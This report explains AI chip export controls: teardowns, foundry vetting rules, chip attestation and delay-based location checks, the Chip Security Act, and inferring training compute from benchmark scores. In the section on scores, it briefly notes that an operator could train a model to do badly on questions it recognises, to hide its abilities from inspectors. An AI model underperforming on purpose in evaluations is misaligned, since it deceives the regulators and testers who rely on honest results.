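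A year later, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor common in Chinese data centres. Geopolitechs says TechInsights found components from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. American controls were supposed to keep such parts from Huawei. TechInsights gave its unpublished report to TSMC, and the US Commerce Department began an investigation that could end in a $1 billion fine for TSMC. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die Sophgo had ordered turned out to match the one in Huawei's processor.

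*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A teardown of one processor is enough to establish that TSMC's dies reached Huawei, but counting them requires order books and shipping records.

TechInsights didn't publish the report, so its exact method and the production dates of its samples don't appear to be public. The delay between manufacture and discovery is therefore uncertain, but it was at least as long as it took to ship the dies, package them, build processors and get one to a laboratory. If the CSIS figure is right, the delay was also long enough for Huawei to acquire a very large stock. Teardown can provide convincing evidence for an investigation, but it is a poor way to stop a shipment.

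Tracing a chip also depends on getting samples. In October 2025, China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List, which bars the company from trading with China and forbids Chinese organisations from dealing with it or giving it data. TechInsights might still buy Chinese chips through third parties, but that would make the chain of custody for its evidence harder to document.

### What a foundry has to establish

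TSMC is a *foundry*, a company that manufactures chips that other companies design. It could easily tell which factory made the dies. The difficulty was knowing what its customer would do with them, and a foundry has strong reasons to believe what a paying customer tells it.

Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to treat an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used with AI processors, as a warning sign. In its January 2025 rule on due diligence, BIS (2025) admitted that this wasn't enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the control limits, and a customer could order a modest die and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts could prevent the foundry from analysing the design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from that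 file anyway. The rule describes persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies, though it doesn't name Huawei.

BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. It now presumes that a logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre technology or anything more advanced is a controlled data-centre chip. Under the January version, a foundry could overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- The designer is on a list of companies that BIS has approved, initially 33 including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, or counts as "authorized" because it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other friendly countries, has no parent in a restricted one and agrees to reporting.
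- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
- A packaging company approved by BIS makes the same attestation.

The transistor count is an approximation that doesn't require the customer's design:

approximate transistors in a die = transistors per square millimetre for the process × die area

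For example, if a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as having 18 billion, well below the limit. If a packaging company puts two of these dies together, the total is 36 billion and the presumption stands. The count is unusually good evidence of how powerful the chip might be, because the foundry knows the density of its own process and can measure the die, so the designer can't lower the count by lying about the design.

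Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on their authorized designers, including the products and quantities sold. A vetting form covers warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a party that seems to be overpaying. BIS originally planned to require designers to apply for approval after 13 April 2026 and to let them keep authorized status for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December.

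The November 2026 rule, better known for its limits on rented computing, removed the two attestation routes for many designers. According to National Law Review, the change applies to designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in China, other countries in the EAR's restricted groups, or the five countries with new licence requirements. These designers generally can no longer rely on a count below 30 billion transistors and must themselves be approved or authorized. A separate provision requires a licence, whatever the destination, for controlled advanced chips whose designer is neither. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so those not already approved would face immediate disruption.

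The day after the rule took effect, The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained American licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

BIS thus moved from measuring the chip, which foundries could do themselves, to vetting the company behind it. Vetting probably blocks the route that Huawei allegedly used, at least when the front company has a visible Chinese parent. Like the customer checks that BIS expects of data centres, it is weak against well-hidden owners.

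### From origin to use

A material's origin can create a legal duty about how it is used. According to Geopolitechs, South Korean media reported that after China introduced rare-earth controls in April 2025, the Chinese government wrote to manufacturers of transformers, batteries, displays and other goods. The letters told them not to supply equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors. A transformer company that receives such a letter has to know whether its transformers contain Chinese dysprosium and who is buying them. Analysing the metal might help a little in detecting Chinese dysprosium, but only customer records can help identify the buyers.

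The gap is even wider for an AI chip, because its use can change after delivery. Two chips cut from neighbouring positions on one wafer share the same silicon, traces of germanium and factory, and could run the same models. AMD's signed records for the two chips would differ in serial number and die coordinates.

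## Can a chip be identified and located after it is sold?

A running chip with a network connection can prove which chip it is, and the delay in its reply shows the farthest away it could be. A chip in a crate can do neither, so regulators must rely on documents, visits and requests to hand it over. In late 2026, Nvidia announced compulsory location checks for some foreign customers, and Congress came close to passing a law requiring some kind of check.

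### A key inside the chip

AMD's signed factory record can be genuine while the chip beside it is a substitute. *Attestation* closes that gap, because the chip itself produces the signature:

1. At manufacture, the maker places a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Later, a verifier sends the chip a *challenge*, which is a random number it has never used before.
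3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature along with its certificate.
4. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, then checks that the maker really issued the certificate and hasn't revoked it.

Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier reply won't work. The chip can also sign a measurement of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, which the verifier compares with the maker's reference values. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, even customers who check Nvidia chips locally depend on Nvidia for the reference values and the certificate status. A regulator would depend on Nvidia in the same way.

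A serial number on a label proves much less, because people can copy or move labels. In the 2026 Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that defendants put manufacturer labels on dummy servers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a quick screen and then requesting attestation from a powered-on chip. This would help the official with her Malaysian data centre only if someone has recorded which certificate belongs to which serial number and which buyer received the chip. The suppliers' monthly reports to BIS don't include these details.

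The method also fails if somebody extracts the key from the chip. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that Nvidia's key is on the silicon itself and hard to remove without highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that adversaries with physical access could extract such keys, and propose recognising each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, which are weak evidence that fingerprints could distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

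Attestation doesn't show how a chip has been used. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no built-in sealed log of its use, and whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge its activity counters.

### From delay to distance

The same exchange of challenge and reply can give a rough location. A server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and back, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds:

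maximum distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres

If a landmark in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from one of the Malaysian H100s after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. The island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to reply over fibre. The official can therefore rule out China, her main concern.

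She can't tell much else. The circle covers about 3 million square kilometres and includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and southern Thailand. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, could in theory answer in 3 milliseconds over a straight, idle cable. If it takes 10, the other 7 went on detours, network equipment and preparing the reply, but she can't see from Singapore how the time was divided. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, gives the example of data that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart.

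More landmarks narrow the region, because the chip has to be inside every circle. If a landmark in Bangkok gets a reply in 14 milliseconds, the chip is also within 1,400 km of Bangkok, which excludes Jakarta. IAPS reports that the error generally ranges from 10 to 1,000 km, but that recent methods have brought the median below 10 km where landmark coverage is excellent. The better figures depend on estimating a likely distance from typical network delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists this estimation among the technical difficulties.

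*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports an experiment with the simpler method, which timed signals between a cloud server and measurement points around the world, then tested the results against the server's true location and 11 false ones. The delays were consistent with the true location and ruled out 9 of the 11 false ones. One of the 169 measurement points that responded gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong. A regulator would therefore need to verify the locations of its measurement points before using them to locate chips.

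GPS would be far more precise than measuring delay, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to fake, and IAPS cites a demonstration that cost about $200. It is harder to fake a delay that makes a chip seem closer than it is. Slowing a reply only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, and a circle covering half the globe would look suspicious.

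IAPS warns that capable adversaries might still cheat by manipulating the network path. Avellar and Grunewald give the same warning and add that someone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. IAPS also notes that most of these techniques come from research on cloud companies that quietly move customers' data abroad to save money, and a smuggling network has more at stake than those companies, while a state has more resources.

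To guard against unusually fast connections, a verifier can base the calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no technology can beat. The 10-millisecond reply then puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, still well short of Hainan. But to rule out Hainan, the reply has to arrive within about 13 milliseconds instead of 20. After experiments with real network delays, IAPS thought that chips that are where they were declared to be might fail this stricter kind of test more than half the time.

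### The prototype and its cost

Developers have demonstrated a basic version of the method on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they used landmarks on Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service. No account of the method's accuracy in this test seems to have been published, so the demonstration is better evidence that the parts work together than that the system would catch a determined smuggler.

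Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the second estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. A landmark would therefore cost about as much per year as one AI processor at the price assumed earlier, so even the largest network would cost little compared with the chips it monitored.

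IAPS's own summary gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. Even $1 million would pay for only 40 of the $25,000 landmarks for one year, leaving nothing for firmware. The lower estimate is presumably based on a much smaller network or cheaper rented servers, which might be enough if the only aim is to show that chips are outside China.

### When the chip is switched off

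Delay-based checks work only once somebody has installed and connected the chip. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, often when a shell company in a third country relabels chips it imported legally and sends them on. Landmarks would not detect this at the time. They might later show that a chip had never come online, but only if somebody kept a list of the chips that should have.

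Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks and five other checks. The ratings in the table are theirs, but the stages are based partly on how each check works.

| Check | Effectiveness | Stage of the chip's life | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | Sale, shipping and arrival | Genuine paperwork |
| Site visit | High | After delivery | A list of the chips that should be there |
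| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | After installation | A genuine live feed |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | After delivery | A genuine live feed and cooperative staff |
| Random return request | High | After delivery, whether or not the chip is running | A register of chips and their owners |
| Delay-based location | High | While the chip is running and connected | Secure keys and trusted landmarks |

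Document tracing, in which an auditor follows a sample of chips through their paperwork, is the only one of the six methods that covers the chips' journey. It is manageable while a chip is with one of the few big distributors, such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro, but distributors usually sell through resellers, which are small, numerous and spread around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document tracing is most practical for checking that American companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

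On a site visit, inspectors read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare them with records of which chips should be there. BIS has little to compare them with, because its own records add up past shipments and don't show what should be in a building today. A visit can still expose a crude fraud without serial numbers, such as when a company has supposedly received 2,000 chips but its building has room for only 200.

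Video is cheaper but gives the operator more control over what the inspector sees, and AI-generated footage has made this problem worse. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using cameras that sign their footage, much as a chip signs a challenge, and making unscripted requests during the session, such as asking staff to hold up a code. Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras in tamper-indicating containers, but those cameras watch material that seldom moves.

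A random return request would require a chip's owner to send it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. BIS would choose the chips by picking serial numbers at random from a register, and staff would check each chip and send it back. An owner whose chips are really in another country would struggle to meet the deadline, and a failure would lead to an investigation.

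Data centres already remove chips from working servers when the chips fail, so removing some for inspection may not be very disruptive. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the Malaysian data centre would replace nine chips a year. BIS could also lend a replacement while it held the original. The figures come from older designs, though. Nvidia's newest systems put 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack, and removing a single chip is probably harder.

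The embassy would need secure storage and people who can recognise a swapped label or a replica. BIS would also need the register, which doesn't exist. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They don't expect any single check to be enough. They prefer to run delay-based checks continuously, use video for occasional confirmation, and send inspectors only when something looks wrong or the export is especially risky.

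### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* quotes the company describing it as a "customer-installed software agent" that monitors the "health, integrity and inventory" of a data centre's chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that the tool estimates location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features, and was still considering options for older generations, including the H100's.

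Nvidia's tool for verifying the identity and location of its chips was optional at first. This made it a weak defence against smuggling, because a company that had diverted its chips would have had no reason to install it. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive Jensen Huang faced senators' questions about diverted chips, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for some customers. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the requirement will apply to overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing, and the US Commerce Department will be able to use the tool's results in audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

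The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, or about fifty data centres the size of the Malaysian one. The seller sets the new requirement, so it may not help with chips that reached their owner through several resellers. CBS also reports that it applies to "some" specialist providers, and a data centre run by a bank or a university might fall outside it. Still, it is a large change for a company whose trade association called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" as recently as March.

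Nvidia may have had fewer doubts in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the tracking bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, according to Foster, they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

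### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would legally require such checks. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. The act will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but neither chamber had voted on the final package when Eastland's report appeared.

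The most detailed recent version is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June. It gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The name suggests something inside the chip, but the definition is much broader:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
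- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks using delays to a trusted landmark;
- any other mechanism that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The text uses "attestation" for the second option, in which a company vouches for its chips. This can be confusing because, in the technical sense, attestation means that a chip produces a signed statement about itself.

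The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and customers, so the act might lead to delay-based checks in Malaysia and little more than annual paperwork in Germany. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the delay-based option is the hardest to evade and that CSET found in September that it was the cheapest. If both claims are true, the department would need a good reason to choose anything else for a high-risk destination.

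Another, less noticed clause would let the department keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current end user, and require companies to supply the information. This record would closely resemble the register that return requests depend on, and the official could also compare it with a chip's signed reply.

The requirement applies when a company exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so it might not cover the 2,000 H100s already in Malaysia as long as nothing about them changed. If the operator transferred 800 of them to a new owner, the requirement would seem to apply to those 800.

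Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need only be "periodic". An operator that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. The objection seems right about the wording, but the June text does not stop the department from requiring surprise visits.

### Objections to compulsory tracking

Critics compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It had a built-in way for law enforcement to read the messages it encrypted, and security experts warned that this would make it less secure for everyone. Supporters answer that a location check doesn't give anyone access to the customer's data. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that a landmark would receive no information about what the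 customer is doing with the chip, or even about its exact location.

This answers the Clipper comparison convincingly, but it doesn't settle whether the added software would be secure. The maker would have to secure a new channel through which the chip responds to outside requests, and a mistake could affect every customer at once. The June text partly reflects this concern by requiring the department to study whether stronger mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities.

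Supporters also deny that the act amounts to government surveillance. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs it, says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is hard to reconcile with the records clause in the June text, which provides for a central record of where every chip is and who uses it. Such a record might help enforcement, but it goes beyond occasional reports of problems.

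Some customers fear that a chip that reports its location could later be shut down remotely. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any "kill switches". Delay-based location doesn't require a kill switch. The June text expressly does not direct the department to require kill switches, restrictions that stop a chip working outside an approved area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks, but it doesn't ban them either, since the department keeps its other powers.

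The industry worries that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers such as Huawei if American chips come with monitoring, but there is also hope that reliable checks could replace some country-wide bans. The June text would require the department to report on whether to relax export rules for chips that carry a security mechanism. The industry's objection would be much weaker if such chips became easier to export, but the report would only make recommendations.

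Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors and require each processor to verify its licence before connecting. Supporters of the current act can fairly say that it only finds chips and doesn't disable them, but that would be harder to say about the new bill.

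## What does a model's measured performance reveal about its use and its hardware?

A test score can show that a model is good enough for some use, but not that anybody is using it that way. It also allows a rough estimate of the computing needed to train the model, though plausible estimates can differ by a factor of 50. It gives almost no indication of which chips trained the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a good test of these limits, because its models' abilities are well documented publicly but very little public evidence exists about its chips.

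### How the tests work

Many of the most detailed public tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the US Commerce Department. Its cyber tests come closest to measuring a dangerous skill directly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes one, ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that repairs the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. For each of 41 flaws, the model can earn up to 16 flags for results ranging from crashing the program to *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The score is the percentage of flags earned.

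Another test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Breaking through it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported results for a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

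That one success may matter more than the average. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has given it initial access.

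Biological skill is harder to test, because the most direct test would be making a pathogen. Testers use substitutes such as exam questions, laboratory troubleshooting problems, or trials of whether novices do harmless laboratory work better with a model's help. CAISI's published suite includes GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. CAISI also has a private set of sensitive biological questions, which GLM-5.2 answered more often than American models did. But this set measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether its answers are correct, so a model could get a worrying result by giving long, wrong answers.

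None of CAISI's published domains is specifically military. A regulator could commission a test of how well a model plans fuel deliveries for an armoured column or identifies vehicles in satellite images, but haulage companies and aid agencies need the same skills.

### From ability to use

The weakness of a capability score as evidence of use can be written in terms of odds:

odds of military use after the test = odds before × (probability of the score if the use is military ÷ probability of the score if the use is civilian)

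Suppose an inspector thinks there is a one in 20 chance that a data centre serves an army. If an army and a hospital would both download the same general-purpose model, its score is equally likely whether the use is military or civilian, so the chance stays at one in 20. Now suppose she finds an army unit's contract for the model, and that such a contract is 50 times more likely to turn up if the use is military. The chance rises to about 72%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one document about a customer can be stronger evidence of use than a whole suite of benchmarks.

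Even a low score rules out few military uses, because many of them don't need a very capable model. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. By then, Chinese military bodies had reportedly been using DeepSeek's models for months.

The evidence for this comes from reports and documents rather than laboratory tests. John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, summarised it in a January letter to the Commerce Secretary, citing reports that the Chinese military had deployed DeepSeek's models in hospitals and in units that plan defence mobilisation. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had found procurement documents and state media reports that pointed to wider tests in command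 and intelligence work.

Procurement records can identify a buyer and a task, which a performance score can't. But a tender shows only what an office wanted to buy, not what it later ran, and the most secret programmes don't publish tenders. Moolenaar also reported the findings second-hand, in a letter where he argued for tighter controls.

He concluded that selling chips to ostensibly civilian users in China will "inevitably" break the restrictions on military use. This is too strong, because a military hospital could run DeepSeek's published models on computers that DeepSeek never owned. The hospital's use of a model therefore doesn't show that any chips in DeepSeek's possession, including those that trained the model, did military work.

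Moolenaar is more convincing about timing. When Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist, and he says that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. A capability test then could hardly have revealed which institutions would later adopt its models.

### Dangerous models that need few chips

A common approximation for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is:

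training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. In a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, the formula counts just those *active* weights.

Fine-tuning a published model with 7 billion weights on 1 billion tokens about a single dangerous subject takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do it in 29 hours, whereas the November rule applies only above 758 H100s. Counting chips would therefore be a poor way to find such a model, although the calculation doesn't show that the model would be any good.

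Models that aren't language models can need even less computing power. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of them, and making them would have been a separate and difficult task.

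A capable model can also run on very little hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models on a single server with four AMD MI250 accelerators, a product from 2021. The server produced about 1,300 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous users. Its accelerators total well under 1% of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, and the framework from Baker and colleagues would also miss a server this small.

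### Scores that are too low or too high

Small choices by the tester can lower a score. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5–10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out the developer's recommended instructions. Scores for the same model on the same test can also differ between reports. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July 2026, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% two weeks later. The gap is nearly three times the standard error, so it probably reflects a difference in set-up more than chance.

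A model that refuses a task can also look unable to do it. CAISI therefore tested American models for cyber skill with their outer safeguards switched off. It tested GLM-5.2 with the safeguards in its weights still in place, although anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. These safeguards probably didn't affect its ExploitBench score much, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

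A model that fails every task in a small test may still be able to do some tasks of that kind. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. But a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20.

These errors are accidental, but an operator with a licence at stake might add deliberate ones. It could submit a weaker model than the one it runs, or train the model to do badly on questions it recognises. Private questions would help against the second trick, as would the fine-tuning that Shavit's design allows. An inspector could also look for odd gaps in ability, such as a model that translates software between programming languages expertly but fails to find simple bugs. A gap wouldn't be proof, though, because honest developers also favour some skills over others.

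Developers normally want their models to look good. In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro, its larger V4 model, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of the benchmarks weren't public, so DeepSeek was less likely to have trained on their questions. V4 Pro came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond (90% against 96%), but was much further behind on CAISI's private software test (44% against 78%) and a semi-private test of abstract reasoning (46% against 79%).

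CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. This check works well when the developer has tried to get a high score. If the developer wanted to hide an ability, its published score would be too low, and matching it would not validate the set-up.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

To compare models across many tests, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the results:

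probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI publishes abilities on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, and this 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

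| Evaluation | Chinese models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
| CAISI, November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | Most capable Chinese model at release, but behind leading US models |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months behind |
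| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 9 benchmarks in four domains | About 6 months behind overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | ExploitBench and The Last Ones | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best US models |

The lags for GLM-5.2 are the time between its release and that of the American model it most resembled. They vary by test. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports separate British results in which GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 narrow cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones, a test that requires a model to combine many skills.

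Export officials can't judge how well chip controls are working from the number of months Chinese developers lag behind alone. The lag could come from having fewer chips, training less on cyber tasks, or using worse methods.

### From a score to training compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide the pieces for a more explicit calculation. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 published scores. Their model resembles CAISI's, but works with the average score on a benchmark:

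score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Scores near 0% or 100% help little in estimating capability, because the curve is almost flat there. For example, V4 Pro's 97% on a high-school mathematics test sets only a loose lower limit on its capability.

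Ho and colleagues then relate capability to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, so *F* = exp((*C* − *b*) ÷ *k*)

The slope *k* is the capability gained from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe. Because the formula for *F* divides by this small number inside an exponential, a small error in *C* produces a large error in *F*. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other in capability, which corresponds to a 3.3-fold difference in compute.

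The larger difficulty is that *b* keeps rising as developers find better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall at all to 50-fold. When they look only at the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, the estimate is ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*:

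| LLaMA family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly fall, most capable models | Yearly fall, best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2–10) | 8-fold (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1–10) | 4-fold (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7–50) | 30-fold (20–40) |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures but had no strong reason to exclude them. They compare their result with a 2024 estimate that the required compute halves roughly every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. That rate is lower than their central figure but well within their range. Their calculation and range also assume that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to test.

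Suppose that training a model to a certain score took 10^25 FLOP a year ago, and that a company now releases a model with the same score. The table gives estimates of the new model's training compute and of the number of H100s that could have supplied it in 60 days at 40% utilisation.

| Assumed yearly fall | Training compute | H100s for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | 4,800 |
| 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,700 |
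| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 800 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 100 |

So the score is compatible with a cluster of anywhere from about 100 to nearly 5,000 chips. If the reference model were two years old, the range would widen from 50-fold to 2,500-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, and this example shows why.

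Scores also depend on how much compute the model uses during the test. In the cyber tests, UK AISI and CAISI let Kimi K3 process up to 100 million tokens in one attempt. A model that works for longer may match one that had more training, and the formula would wrongly attribute the gain to training compute or better algorithms.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The developer typically sends the stronger "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" to reproduce its answers. The student gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training without repeating the computation.

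Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated algorithmic progress, because the teacher's compute can distort the relationship between a student model's capability and its own training compute. If distillation raised a student's capability by 0.3 units, the formula would overestimate its training compute about sixfold. An inspector might then search for thousands of chips that never existed, when much of the computing had taken place in the teacher's data centre, perhaps legally and in another country.

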